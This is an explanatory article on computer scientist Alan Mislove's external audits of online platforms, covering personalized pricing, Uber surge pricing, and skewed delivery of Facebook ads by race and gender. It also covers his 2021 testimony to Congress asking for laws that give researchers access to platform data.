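# Alan Mislove on algorithm audits, platform transparency and researchers' access to data

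## Who Alan Mislove is and why he wants audits done from outside

Alan Mislove is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. He studies large online platforms such as Facebook, Uber and Google Search by testing them from outside, without the companies' permission or inside access to their data. Researchers call this algorithmic auditing. An auditor systematically varies the inputs to an automated system, measures the outputs, and infers from the pattern how the system treats different people. For example, an auditor might search for the same hotel at the same moment in browsers on an iPhone and a laptop, and record whether the prices match.

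Mislove came to auditing from network measurement. In 2008, while he was a doctoral student at Rice University, he published a paper with three colleagues on detecting whether internet providers were blocking BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. He joined Northeastern in 2009. The CV he posted in about 2022 lists studies of personalized web search (2013), online shop prices (2014), Uber fares (2015), pricing on Amazon's marketplace (2016) and bias on freelance hiring sites (2017), then a series of papers on Facebook's advertising system. Nearly all have several authors, many of them his doctoral students.

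In September 2021, Mislove testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about researchers' access to social media data. He worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from January 2023 to August 2024, where his last post was Deputy US Chief Technology Officer for Privacy, according to *Alan Mislove*, his Northeastern University faculty profile. On his website, he describes that job as work on AI, privacy and the government's use of technology, and says he was also a Senior Privacy Expert at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

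### Internal, commissioned and external audits

People use "audit" for different arrangements. In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its system. In a commissioned audit, the company hires outsiders and gives them access. In an external audit, people who don't work for the company test the system without depending on its permission. Most of Mislove's audits are external, and he argues publicly that society needs them.

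The worry about internal and commissioned audits is that a company can get credit for them without fixing anything. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing" and gives an example from privacy law. When the Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy program. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period, in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Part of the problem was that such an assessment measures a company against its own goals, whereas a proper audit uses a standard set by someone else.

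Auditors hired by a company can still criticize it harshly. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it with Megan Cacace, a partner at a law firm. Their 89-page final report of July 2020 called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights." Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the two auditors were independent enough, but it faults the audit for having no standard fixed in advance and no means to make the company act.

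An external audit does not solve that second problem, since an outsider cannot force a company to act either. Outsiders can choose what to investigate and what to publish, but they see much less of the system than insiders do.

### The argument for independence

In *Written Testimony of Alan Mislove*, Mislove (2021) argued for outside research on social media platforms. He told Congress that the platforms now carry a large share of personal conversation, political messaging and news, and that they also affect who hears about jobs and other opportunities. He argued that working out how all this affects people is too big a task for the platforms alone, even if they have the best intentions.

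This step alone supports having more researchers, who could be company employees or contractors. The argument for making them independent is about incentives. Companies' own researchers presumably see data that outsiders never get, but companies can withhold findings for public relations reasons. Mislove cited a report that Facebook had reportedly held back that summer because it showed that the platform's top-performing story was covid-19 misinformation. Kevin Leicht, a sociologist who testified beside him, drew a comparison with tobacco, saying that nobody relied on the industry's own institute to tell them whether smoking was safe. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *The Disinformation Black Box* (2022), the subcommittee's senior Republican, Jay Obernolte, largely agreed. He doubted that data a platform hands over voluntarily would ever be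 unbiased, because the commercial incentive is too strong. He also argued that the companies need to be involved because they understand their algorithms best, and that they have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets.

Mislove finally pointed to past results. He and his co-authors had found bugs in how Uber calculated prices, and had privately told Facebook about several ways a malicious advertiser could extract users' private data. Both companies fixed the faults. These cases show that outsiders can find real problems that insiders missed or left alone, but not that outsiders are better at finding them, because nobody outside Uber or Facebook knows how many faults the companies' own engineers found and fixed in the same years.

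The incentive argument seems the strongest of the three. It would hold even if every company researcher were honest and capable, because it is about who decides whether a finding reaches the public.

### Three ways to get data, and what each costs

Mislove described to Congress three ways outsiders can get data without permission or inside access, and he was frank about their weaknesses.

He is best known for running experiments on the platforms themselves. His group bought ads on Facebook to study how the company chooses who sees an ad. Facebook's public ad library gave only coarse figures, but advertisers received detailed data on each ad's cost and the share of its viewers who were men or women. Bill Foster, the subcommittee's chairman, found it odd that researchers should have to pay the subject of their study for data. Mislove reported that his team spent more than $25,000 on the ads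 and more than a year working out how to use the ad system to take measurements.

For that money, the team learned mostly about its own ads. An advertiser can show that the delivery algorithm has a certain property, but it is much harder to show how much that property affects the millions of ads other people run. Other groups may also be unable to repeat the work. Some features are open only to accounts with a long history, and a platform can close an account at any time, so the team kept copies of all its data.

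Foster also worried at the hearing that Facebook might recognize Mislove and show him misleading results, and he noted that ride-hailing companies had been caught doing similar things. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript, Mislove said that his team worried about this too, so it used several accounts, some of which it did not disclose to Facebook, and checked that the results agreed. The check is sensible, but matching results are evidence against special treatment only if Facebook has not worked out who owns the undisclosed accounts.

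Obernolte, who is a computer scientist himself, also pointed out that these systems learn from what users do, so a test affects the system being tested. Mislove answered that his team can sometimes separate the effect of users' reactions from that of the software by designing ads that look identical to people but different to the software. If the ads then reach different audiences, the viewers' reactions cannot be the reason.

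A second way is to recruit ordinary users to donate their data, usually by installing a browser extension or a mobile app. This shows what real people see, which an advertiser's account cannot show. But researchers generally pay the volunteers, a large and representative group is hard to assemble, and collecting data on phones is technically awkward. Platforms have also used technical and legal means to stop such projects, even when users had consented.

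Researchers can also use the summary figures that platforms publish. This is the easiest route but requires the most trust. Researchers have to get access, find out whether the figures are useful for science, and then believe that the company added them up correctly. Shortly before the hearing, it emerged that a dataset Facebook had given academics through a project named Social Science One left out about half of US users. Researchers who had only the totals had no obvious way to notice the omission, which cast doubt on many studies that relied on the dataset.

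### What the price studies found

The 2014 study of online shop prices that Mislove wrote with Aniko Hannak, Christo Wilson and others combined the first two methods. The researchers recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and asked them to search for products on 16 shopping and travel sites. According to the researchers' article for the public, which TechCentral republished, an automated browser served as a control. It ran the same searches at the same time as each person but stored no cookies, the small files by which a site recognizes a returning visitor. If the person and the automated browser saw different results, the person's identity or history might be the reason.

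They looked for price discrimination, which is showing people different prices for the same product, and price steering, which is showing the same products in a different order so that some shoppers see the expensive ones first. Nine of the 16 sites personalized their results in some way, as Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* reported, and in some cases the price differed by hundreds of dollars.

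The researchers could see that two recruits got different results but could not isolate the cause, because every real shopper brings years of searches, clicks and purchases that the researchers know nothing about, as they explained in The Conversation's *Buyer beware*. So they ran further experiments in which they controlled the device and the browsing history themselves. According to a summary by Northeastern University, Home Depot and Travelocity changed what they showed to people on mobile devices. Priceline returned slightly different hotels, in a different order, to users who had earlier clicked on or booked cheap rooms. Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave members lower hotel prices.

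That last practice was fairly harmless, since the two sites clearly marked the prices as members' deals, according to the research group's own page at Northeastern University. Travelocity, by contrast, gave no sign that it had altered prices for users of Apple's mobile devices. The group also reports there that, of the ten general retailers in these experiments, only Home Depot showed personalization that the researchers could reproduce. The tests with real shoppers had found personalization at four, so the audit could not explain the differences that customers saw at the other three.

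In his 2021 testimony, Mislove summed up this work by saying that popular shopping sites "often" use techniques such as price discrimination to maximize profit at users' expense. "Often" is fair if he was counting sites, nine out of 16, but too strong if he was counting searches, because most of the experiments showed no steering or discrimination, as the trade publication RetailWire noted in October 2014.

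He has since put the point more cautiously. In November 2024 he spoke to El País for Pérez Colomé's *Los algoritmos tienen el poder de influir en la gente*, which the Ecuadorian site Primicias reprinted. Mislove recalled that about ten years earlier people were sure that airlines showed different customers different fares, because two people searching for the same flight would get different prices. His team spent a year designing experiments and controlling variables, and found that the suspicion was true only in very specific circumstances. Some apps charged differently on a phone and on a computer, and some sites set prices by the country where the buyer seemed to be, but the difference was almost always due to chance.

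He applied the same caution to politics. A chart circulating on X, formerly Twitter, purported to show that the platform recommended more right-wing content. Mislove said that even if the pattern was real, the algorithm might be promoting that content, or right-wing users might be more active. He did not know which, but said he could design an experiment to find out. This is a demanding standard of proof, and much popular criticism of platforms does not meet it, including some that his own research has encouraged.

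The Uber study shows how an external audit can help assess a company's justification for a practice. Uber multiplies its fares when demand exceeds the supply of cars, and the usual defense of this surge pricing is that higher fares bring more drivers onto the road. Le Chen, Mislove and Wilson examined the system in 2015. According to press coverage reproduced by Northeastern University, they concluded that, at a local scale, surge prices had a strong negative effect on passenger demand and only a weak positive effect on the number of cars, so they balanced supply and demand mainly by deterring passengers. The study also found the bugs that Uber later fixed.

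Mislove's name has come up again in the argument over prices at McDonald's. In an article about the company's use of AI, the Miami Herald credited him with work on a study and quoted him on how customers react: "Consumers think this is very unfair." The quote doesn't establish whether McDonald's charges different people different prices. The best-documented allegation is about prices at each restaurant, and comes from a Reuters investigation of September 2026. According to *Reinventing the McRipoff* (2026), by Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that campaigns against such pricing, Reuters found that McDonald's uses an AI pricing engine to recommend an "optimal price" for each menu item at each of its nearly 14,000 US restaurants, based on what that restaurant's customers will pay. McDonald's answered that AI does not set the price of a Big Mac. The group points out that in 2023 an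 executive told investors the company would use customer data to "personalize with even greater precision."

The 2014 design would catch only part of this. An auditor could detect personalized prices in the app by comparing two phones in the same restaurant, one with a long purchase history and one without. To detect a price that is the same for everyone in the restaurant but higher than in the next town, the auditor would have to compare restaurants and then rule out rents, wages and local competition as the explanation.

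### An audit with the company's help, and money from companies

Mislove has also audited a company with its cooperation. In March 2021, six months before he made the case for independence to Congress, he co-authored *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an audit of pymetrics, a firm whose software screens job candidates. Northeastern University lists Frida Polli, who co-founded pymetrics, as a co-author. The audit was not external by the definitions above.

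It used the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US regulators apply to hiring. The auditor divides the share of each group that passes the screen by the share for the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that the procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.7, and the tool fails. If 40 women pass, the ratio is 0.8 and the tool just passes. The rule is simple and nobody can adjust it to suit the client, so it is already a firmer basis for an audit than Facebook's civil rights audit had. But it only compares pass rates. Software that picked candidates by lottery would usually pass, so a good score is no evidence that the tool can recognize a capable worker.

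The researchers had a real reason to cooperate with the company. An outsider can send invented applicants through a hiring tool, but only the company and its clients have the records of how real applicants fared. Still, Mislove's argument about incentives applies here as much as it does to Facebook. When someone from the audited firm helps write the report, readers have to rely more on the academic authors' integrity and on the terms they agreed. The audit is better evidence that companies can allow inspection than that any particular product is fair.

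Some of Mislove's research money has come from technology companies. He lists a $49,000 research award from Google in 2011, for work on fake accounts that manipulate online ratings, and a $60,000 grant from Facebook in July 2018, held jointly with the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi. The Facebook grant was for protecting privacy in the statistics that advertisers receive, and it came after he discovered a leak in that system. He has also received smaller sums from Amazon and others. His public funding is far larger. In 2019, the National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern $799,000 in a single grant for research on the risks of targeted advertising.

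When Mislove told Congress that he works independently, he defined independence in terms of permission and access and left out funding. A stricter definition would include it, and readers of any audit should know who paid the auditor. His record offers some reassurance, though it is only one case. In April 2019, nine months after the Facebook grant, he and his colleagues reported that the company's ad delivery system skewed audiences by race and gender, even when the advertiser had not asked for it.

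## Why removing race, gender and age from a system is not enough

Before 2019, the debate about discrimination in online ads was mostly about what advertisers did. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, showed that they could buy housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity." Mislove and his colleagues argue that it is not enough to leave protected attributes such as race, gender and age out of the advertiser's options and the software's inputs, an approach called attribute blindness. They reason that other data can stand in for the missing attribute and that the platform itself chooses who sees an ad.

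### How an ad reaches a person

An advertiser writes an ad, sets a budget and chooses who may see the ad (ad targeting). This audience is usually much larger than the budget can cover, so the platform chooses which people in it see the ad (ad delivery). Whenever a user opens a page with room for an ad, the platform runs an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that user.

Price used to settle the auction, Mislove explained in News@Northeastern's *Advertisers might not know it, but Facebook's ad delivery service still discriminates* (2019), but Facebook now adds its own estimate of relevance. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, give the formula for an ad's total value:

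total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Facebook's estimate of the probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Ad quality is a score that is lower for scams and clickbait. The ad with the highest total value wins.

Suppose a lumber company and a rival advertiser each bid $1 for a click, neither mentions gender, and their ads have the same quality score. The software estimates that a certain man has a 3% chance of clicking the lumber ad and a certain woman has a 1% chance, and that each has a 2% chance of clicking the rival ad. The lumber ad wins the man's auction, with an expected value of 3 cents against 2, and loses the woman's, with 1 cent against 2. She never sees the lumber ad, even though her estimated chance of clicking it is a third of his.

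The software can make such estimates without data on anyone's gender. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 men and 20% of 1,000 women have some permitted trait, such as following a page about pickup trucks. A system that selects everyone with the trait gets 800 men and 200 women. Its audience is 80% male even though it never used gender, because the trait is a proxy for gender.

Deleting one strong proxy may not help much, because weak ones add up. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women have each of three traits, and that having one makes the others no more or less likely. From 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a system that requires all three traits selects 216 men and 64 women, so its audience is 77% male. Real systems use far more than three traits. Mislove speaks of millions of inputs that correlate with protected attributes, including where people live, where they went to college and which pages they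 have liked (Callahan, *Mislove's Research Reveals Persisting Bias in Facebook AD tools*).

### The 2019 experiments

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova, Mislove and colleagues tested whether delivery alone could skew an ad's audience. They ran sets of ads on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and targeting, and changed only the ad's content and the page it linked to. The question was open at the time. When the US housing department sued Facebook in March 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a role in discrimination.

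Facebook tells advertisers the gender, age and region of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The team inferred race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded a list with only white voters from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington and only Black voters from areas such as Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported a viewer in Raleigh, the researchers counted that person as white. They could not infer race for the deliveries outside the chosen areas, which were about 10% of the total.

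They then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, 75% Black for taxi driver ads, and more than 65% female and more than 75% Black for janitor ads. For housing ads, the team found little skew by gender, but the share of Black users ranged from 51% to over 72% depending on the property.

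These percentages mean little on their own, because even a plain ad that linked to Google reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, although the lists held equal numbers of Black and white voters. More of the Black voters may have been on Facebook, or they may have been cheaper to reach. The evidence of skew is the difference between ads that ran side by side. The racial figures for jobs are also weaker evidence than those for housing, because the team repeated only the housing ads with the races and regions swapped, so that a regional difference in demand could not be mistaken for a racial one.

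Price can skew an audience too. When the researchers ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so a campaign with a low budget loses the auctions to show them ads. Price cannot explain the differences between jobs, though, because all the job ads had the same budget and faced the same competitors.

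### Pictures that only software could see

Viewers' reactions do not seem to have caused the skew. The researchers saw it from the very start of each run, before the software could have learned that women were ignoring the lumber ad and stopped showing it to them. When the researchers swapped the pictures in a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates.

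For a cleaner test, the researchers took five pictures they expected to interest men and five they expected to interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. Each copy looked like a white square on a screen, but the file still contained the picture. When the ads were open to all US adults, the audience was about 60% male for the masculine pictures and about 45% male for the feminine ones, whether or not the picture was visible. People could not tell the transparent ads apart, so software that read the files must have caused the difference in audiences.

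This rules out the influence of reactions to those particular ads, but not of reactions to earlier ones. Mello-Klein explains in *NULab Core Faculty Alan Mislove Co-Authors Research on Discriminatory Ad Algorithms* that Facebook trains its delivery system on records of who clicked on past ads. The estimates may therefore be a fair summary of people's past behavior.

### Is it discrimination if people's interests differ?

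The software may be right about what people want. With identical targeting, an ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while an ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white. Ali and colleagues accept that the system may have been working as intended in this case. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, report a more general version of the point from earlier work by Baumann and colleagues. If groups engage with an ad at different rates, equal delivery makes advertising less effective, even when the predictions are perfectly accurate.

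The argument is weaker for jobs. Average interest is a poor guide to whether an individual woman would like to work in a lumber yard. A woman who would can pick up a newspaper aimed at men, but she can't find out which ads Facebook didn't show her. Interest also doesn't always explain the skew. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad for careers in science and technology that reached more men than women, even though women who saw it were more likely than men to click.

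Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether the skew reflects who is qualified. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed the same skills but were at companies with different gender make-ups, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. They found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but none on LinkedIn. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, cites their work as evidence that a platform can reproduce the gender make-up of an occupation regardless of how the advertiser targets the ad.

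Skew is not illegal in itself, and Ali and colleagues don't claim that it is always wrong. US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit, but not for cosmetics. Even for jobs, the researchers say only that the skew is "potentially discriminatory." An experiment can't establish more than that, since a court would also have to decide who was responsible and whether there was a justification. Their results describe only the ads they bought.

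### A tool built without protected attributes

A civil rights settlement soon let the team directly test the effect of removing such attributes. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others had sued Facebook in March 2018 for letting landlords keep protected groups from seeing housing ads. In the settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

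Facebook also agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. For these ads, the tool could no longer use age, gender, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and some other profile fields. It could still use profession and field of study, which are fairly good clues to gender. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

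In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh, Mislove and colleagues compared the two tools. They uploaded lists of voters whose demographic and political make-up they knew, had each tool build an audience from each list, and measured the make-up of those audiences. For gender, they ran the same ad to both audiences and checked the gender breakdown of the people who saw it. For race and politics, they took a separate, much larger sample of voters and estimated what share of each group was in the audience.

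| List uploaded | Measure | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among viewers | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among viewers | over 99% | over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of Black / white sample included | 61% / 16% | 62% / 12% |
| White voters | Share of Black / white sample included | 17% / 42% | 10% / 36% |
| Democrats | Share of Democratic / Republican sample included | 52% / 32% | 42% / 26% |
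| Republicans | Share of Democratic / Republican sample included | 28% / 50% | 25% / 47% |

Removing the protected attributes reduced the gender skew by about five percentage points but did not eliminate it. The results for race are less certain because most people in the audiences were not in the voter records. Sapiezynski and colleagues call these results suggestive rather than conclusive. When they repeated the race test with 20 new samples for each group, the skew persisted but was slightly smaller with the new tool.

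Few real advertisers would upload a list of 10,000 women, so the team also tried advertising to people who resemble an employer's current staff, as an employer might do in good faith. They used Facebook as the employer and found its staff by generating millions of possible company email addresses, of which about 11,000 matched users. They then showed a job ad to the Special Ad audience built from this list, and 88% of the people who saw it were men. An audience built from random phone numbers was 54% male.

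Mislove told Callahan that "we're not accusing Facebook of being in violation of the settlement." The company had apparently built what it promised, but that was inadequate. Facebook's spokesman replied, correctly, that an advertiser determined to discriminate can do so in any medium, but the imaginary employer in the test was trying not to discriminate.

The result was also evidence against a rule that the US housing department proposed in August 2019. Under the proposal, a company accused of discriminating through an algorithm could defend itself by showing that the inputs did not rely materially on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected attributes and that the model was predictive. This test is stricter than just leaving out gender, but a system could still pass it by combining many proxies that were each too weak to count as close.

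### The person in the picture

An ad's content can supply the information about race, gender or age that was removed from a system. Kaplan and colleagues, including Mislove, bought 100 stock photographs of people, balanced by race, gender and age, and used them in otherwise identical ads. To measure delivery by race, they ran two copies of each ad, one targeting white voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina, and the other targeting Black voters in Florida and white voters in North Carolina. Reversing the states removed the regional weakness of the 2019 job ads. Less than 1% of deliveries fell outside the two states.

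Ads with photographs of Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for ads with photographs of white people. Ads with pictures of children went more to women, while those with pictures of teenage girls went mostly to men. Men over 55 saw a disproportionate number of ads with young women in them.

Photographs also differ in lighting, clothing and expression, which could have affected delivery. So the team used an image generator to make versions of the same face that varied in race, gender and age, with as little else changed as possible. The racial skew persisted. Images of synthetic Black adults reached an audience that was 81% Black, compared with 50% for images of synthetic white adults. The control was imperfect, because making a face more feminine also tended to give it a bigger smile.

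In realistic job ads the effect was smaller. On average, a Black face raised the share of Black viewers by about 10 percentage points, and the gender of the face made no significant difference. But the audience for one lumber ad was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. Mislove told Mello-Klein that "race and gender are predictive of whether somebody's going to click," so a system built to get clicks uses them.

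*Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), a field experiment on Meta's platforms, gives reason to doubt that clicks and likes are the whole explanation. In one set of four ads, Meta's budget optimization spent 83% of the money on the two photos with lighter skin and 17% on the two with darker skin, although about 26% of viewers liked each kind. The set cost only about $42, so the difference may have been due to chance.

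### How fewer options can mean more skew

In his 2021 testimony, Mislove argued that removing targeting options can make skew worse. An advertiser who cannot narrow the audience has to target a larger one. The budget then covers a smaller fraction of that audience, so the delivery system determines more of who sees the ad.

The results with the transparent pictures lend some support. When the team targeted lists that matched a few hundred thousand users, the masculine and feminine pictures differed by only 4 percentage points in the share of men they reached. When it targeted all US adults, the gap was about 15 points. But Mislove told Congress that his group's work had "demonstrated" the effect, which slightly overstates the evidence. The experiment varied audience size but did not compare real advertisers' ads before and after Facebook removed targeting options, and some advertisers may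 have used those options to exclude people.

Kaplan and colleagues point out that restrictions on targeting also take away a way to correct a skewed audience. An employer whose ad reaches mostly women cannot buy extra views among men, because Facebook no longer allows job ads to target by gender. On their project website, Kaplan and colleagues write of the "futility" of removing sensitive options. That seems too strong, since the 2019 settlement did make it harder for a landlord to exclude people openly.

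Advertisers can still target groups deliberately after a platform bans the options for doing so. In *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied Facebook ads from before the 2022 US midterm elections, after platforms had removed options such as inferred political leaning, religion and ethnicity. They found that major political advertisers had switched to innocuous-looking options that divided people along the same lines.

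### A real campaign on Google

The newest evidence helps address the concern that researchers' own ads are not typical. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was advertising a website for small-business owners on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but in data from April to November 2024, they found a consistent skew toward users whom Google labeled male. They also cite a California food benefit campaign that reached too few Spanish speakers.

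So skew also occurs outside Facebook and outside experiments. But the Google study is weaker evidence about the cause. Ali and colleagues compared ads that ran at the same time and were aimed at the same audience, whereas Corpus and Koenecke compared the people who saw the agency's ads with the state's population. A search ad appears only to people who search for certain words. If more men than women searched for advice on starting a business, the audience would be mostly male even if the delivery system treated everyone alike.

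### Measuring and correcting skew requires the missing data

These researchers could not have found a skew without knowing, or at least estimating, the race or gender of the people an ad reached. If a platform holds no such data, the skew may continue, and nobody can measure it. Only some states list race in their voter records, so auditors often have to infer it from names and addresses, and errors in the inference hide skew.

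Suppose one ad reaches an audience that is 70% Black and another reaches an audience that is 50% Black, and the auditor mislabels a fifth of each race as the other. The audiences will appear to be 62% and 50% Black, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 12, which the auditor could easily miss in a small sample. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) confirm that such errors cause auditors to miss real skew in paired ads like these, and they offer a method that adjusts for the expected error.

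Researchers can measure skew without exposing anyone. The Facebook studies used only totals, so the researchers never learned which individuals saw an ad. Correcting a skew is more intrusive, because the platform or the advertiser has to act on people's attributes. In early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke reduced the agency's skew by splitting its budget between several campaigns, using the gender labels that Google assigns to target people. Google infers many of these labels from browsing, and people have little control over them. Google gives advertisers no direct way to target users without a label, but the design did not exclude them. These users are more likely to be poor or nonbinary, and a campaign aimed only at users labeled male or female would miss them. US advertisers can't use this remedy for housing, job and credit ads, because platforms forbid them to target those ads by gender.

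One possible remedy doesn't require protected attributes. Ali and colleagues suggest that a platform could show job and housing ads to a random sample of the targeted audience, and Mislove told Mello-Klein that advertisers should be able to refuse optimization on such ads. This would remove the skew from relevance estimates. But if the platform still sold each view by auction, advertisers with low budgets could still be outbid for the more expensive users. Someone would also still have to count who saw the ads to know whether the remedy had worked.

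## What data he wants platforms to give researchers

In September 2021, Mislove mainly asked Congress for a law requiring platforms to give researchers data. No US law then required this, so a study could continue only as long as the company tolerated it. Mislove wrote in his testimony that researchers were relying on the platforms' "good will," and he thought this was becoming less tenable as the platforms became more entrenched.

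### What researchers could get in 2021

The main public source on Facebook's ads was its ad library, a searchable archive. For political ads, the library gave a broad range for the amount spent and a superficial breakdown of who saw the ad, but nothing about whom the advertiser had targeted. It gave none of this for other ads, so researchers couldn't use it to check whether a job ad had reached mostly men.

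Facebook offered approved researchers a little more. One program covered the targeting of political ads over a single three-month period, but it left out ads with fewer than 100 views, which Mislove thought were probably a large share of the total. Researchers could not share the data, so only others whom Facebook had approved could check published results against it. Approval didn't guarantee good data either, as academics had just learned that one Facebook dataset left out about half of US users.

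Facebook also took action against researchers who collected data themselves. Laura Edelson, then a doctoral student at New York University, testified beside Mislove about her team's browser extension, Ad Observer, which recorded the ads Facebook and YouTube showed to 16,000 volunteers. In *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, Edelson (2021) reported that the volunteers' data revealed more than 100,000 political ads missing from Facebook's archive. Facebook told the team in October 2020 to shut down the extension and delete the data, and in August 2021 it suspended the researchers' accounts. The extension kept working, but the team lost access to the ad library's data feed and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how public posts perform. In Germany, the research group AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram after Facebook threatened legal action.

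Facebook said it was protecting privacy and cited a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Two days later, the agency's acting head of consumer protection responded that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Edelson said that the extension collected no personal information about its users, and that the only names it collected were those of advertisers, whose ads were already public.

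### The data he asked for

Mislove set out for Congress what a law should cover, though he did not give a finished list. It should include ads as well as ordinary posts, because advertising pays for the platforms. It should also require different information about different kinds of content. An ad has a target audience, for example, while a Facebook group has members and posts.

Mislove particularly wanted platforms to share data about audiences. They had mostly published data about which content was popular, and much less about who saw it. He wanted totals showing the demographics of the people who saw each kind of content. For ads, he wanted the make-up of both the audience the advertiser targeted and the audience the ad reached.

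In 2021, Facebook published a breakdown of the people who saw political ads and Google published a breakdown of the people targeted, but neither published both. Someone with only one of these figures can't tell whether a skew came from targeting or delivery. Suppose that 80% of an ad's viewers are men. If the advertiser targeted an audience that was 80% male, the ad went to a fair cross-section of it. If the targeted audience was half male, the skew arose during delivery.

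### What a political advertiser can learn

*Ad Delivery Algorithms*, a 2021 study that Mislove co-authored, shows how much more an advertiser can learn than a user of the ad library. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues asked whether a political campaign on Facebook can reach people who disagree with it. They registered as a political advertiser and spent over $13,000, mostly on copies of real ads for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. When the team designed the study in 2019, each had spent more on Facebook than any other major candidate in his party.

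The team ran one ad for each candidate for a week. They aimed each ad at two audiences of over 30,000 people, one that Facebook had classed as likely to engage with conservative content and the other with liberal content. Each combination of ad and audience had a budget of $100 a day, and the team paid for views, not clicks. In the conservative audience, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad reached 17,964, about 18% fewer. In the liberal audience, the Sanders ad cost $21 per 1,000 people reached and the Trump ad cost over $40.

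To rule out viewers' reactions as the cause, the team also ran ads that looked identical to everyone, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Anyone who clicked went to a government website, but when Facebook's software inspected the link, the team's server sent it campaign material for either Trump or Sanders. When the software received one candidate's material, the ad cost 1.4 times as much to show to the other side.

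Researchers could not have learned any of this from the ad library, which did not list target audiences and gave spending in ranges too broad to work out what a campaign paid to reach each person.

Like most such experiments, the study is limited to the team's own ads. It also found a skew with only some of its audiences. When the team built audiences from North Carolina voter records, the Sanders ad's audience was almost 70% Democratic and the Trump ad's was less than 40%. When the team used lists of political donors, there was no significant difference, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about those people.

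In the political study, skew tended to be smaller for larger audiences. This fits poorly with Mislove's argument to Congress that removing targeting options makes skew worse by enlarging the audiences advertisers target. Ali and colleagues suggest this is because a large audience contains enough people whom Facebook expects to like the ad, whatever their politics. Data on the audiences that real advertisers target and those they actually reach would help show how audience size affects skew.

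### The platform's role and the users' role

Mislove also wanted the data to separate what a platform does from what its users do. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript, he said existing tools often let researchers find malicious users, such as people who spread misinformation, but did not show how far the platform amplified it.

Edelson's team found that, on Facebook, posts from news sources that regularly spread misinformation got six times as much engagement, such as likes and shares, as posts from factual sources. Facebook objected that the study measured who engaged with content, not who saw it. Mislove pointed out that Facebook did not give researchers data on who saw it.

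Suppose a false story on Facebook gets 600 reactions and a true one gets 100. If Facebook showed each story 10,000 times, people were six times as likely to react to the false one, and researchers should study why people like false stories. If it showed the false story 60,000 times and the true one 10,000 times, people reacted to both at the same rate, and researchers should study why so many people saw the false one.

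View counts would not fully answer that second question, since they don't show whether a story reached many people because the algorithm promoted it or because their friends shared it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, point to Twitter's audit of itself, which showed that the platform amplified the political right more than the left but, even with the company's own data, could not show why. The data on Mislove's list would help researchers find skews across millions of real ads and posts, but they would still need experiments, or access to the algorithm's scores, to establish the cause.

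### Users' rights and legal protection for researchers

Representative Sean Casten asked at the hearing whether things would improve if people owned the data that platforms hold about them. As a step in that direction, Mislove suggested giving users a legal right to all the data a company has on them. Facebook already let people download some of their data but left out a lot. Users with a full copy could donate it to researchers, who would not need the company's cooperation.

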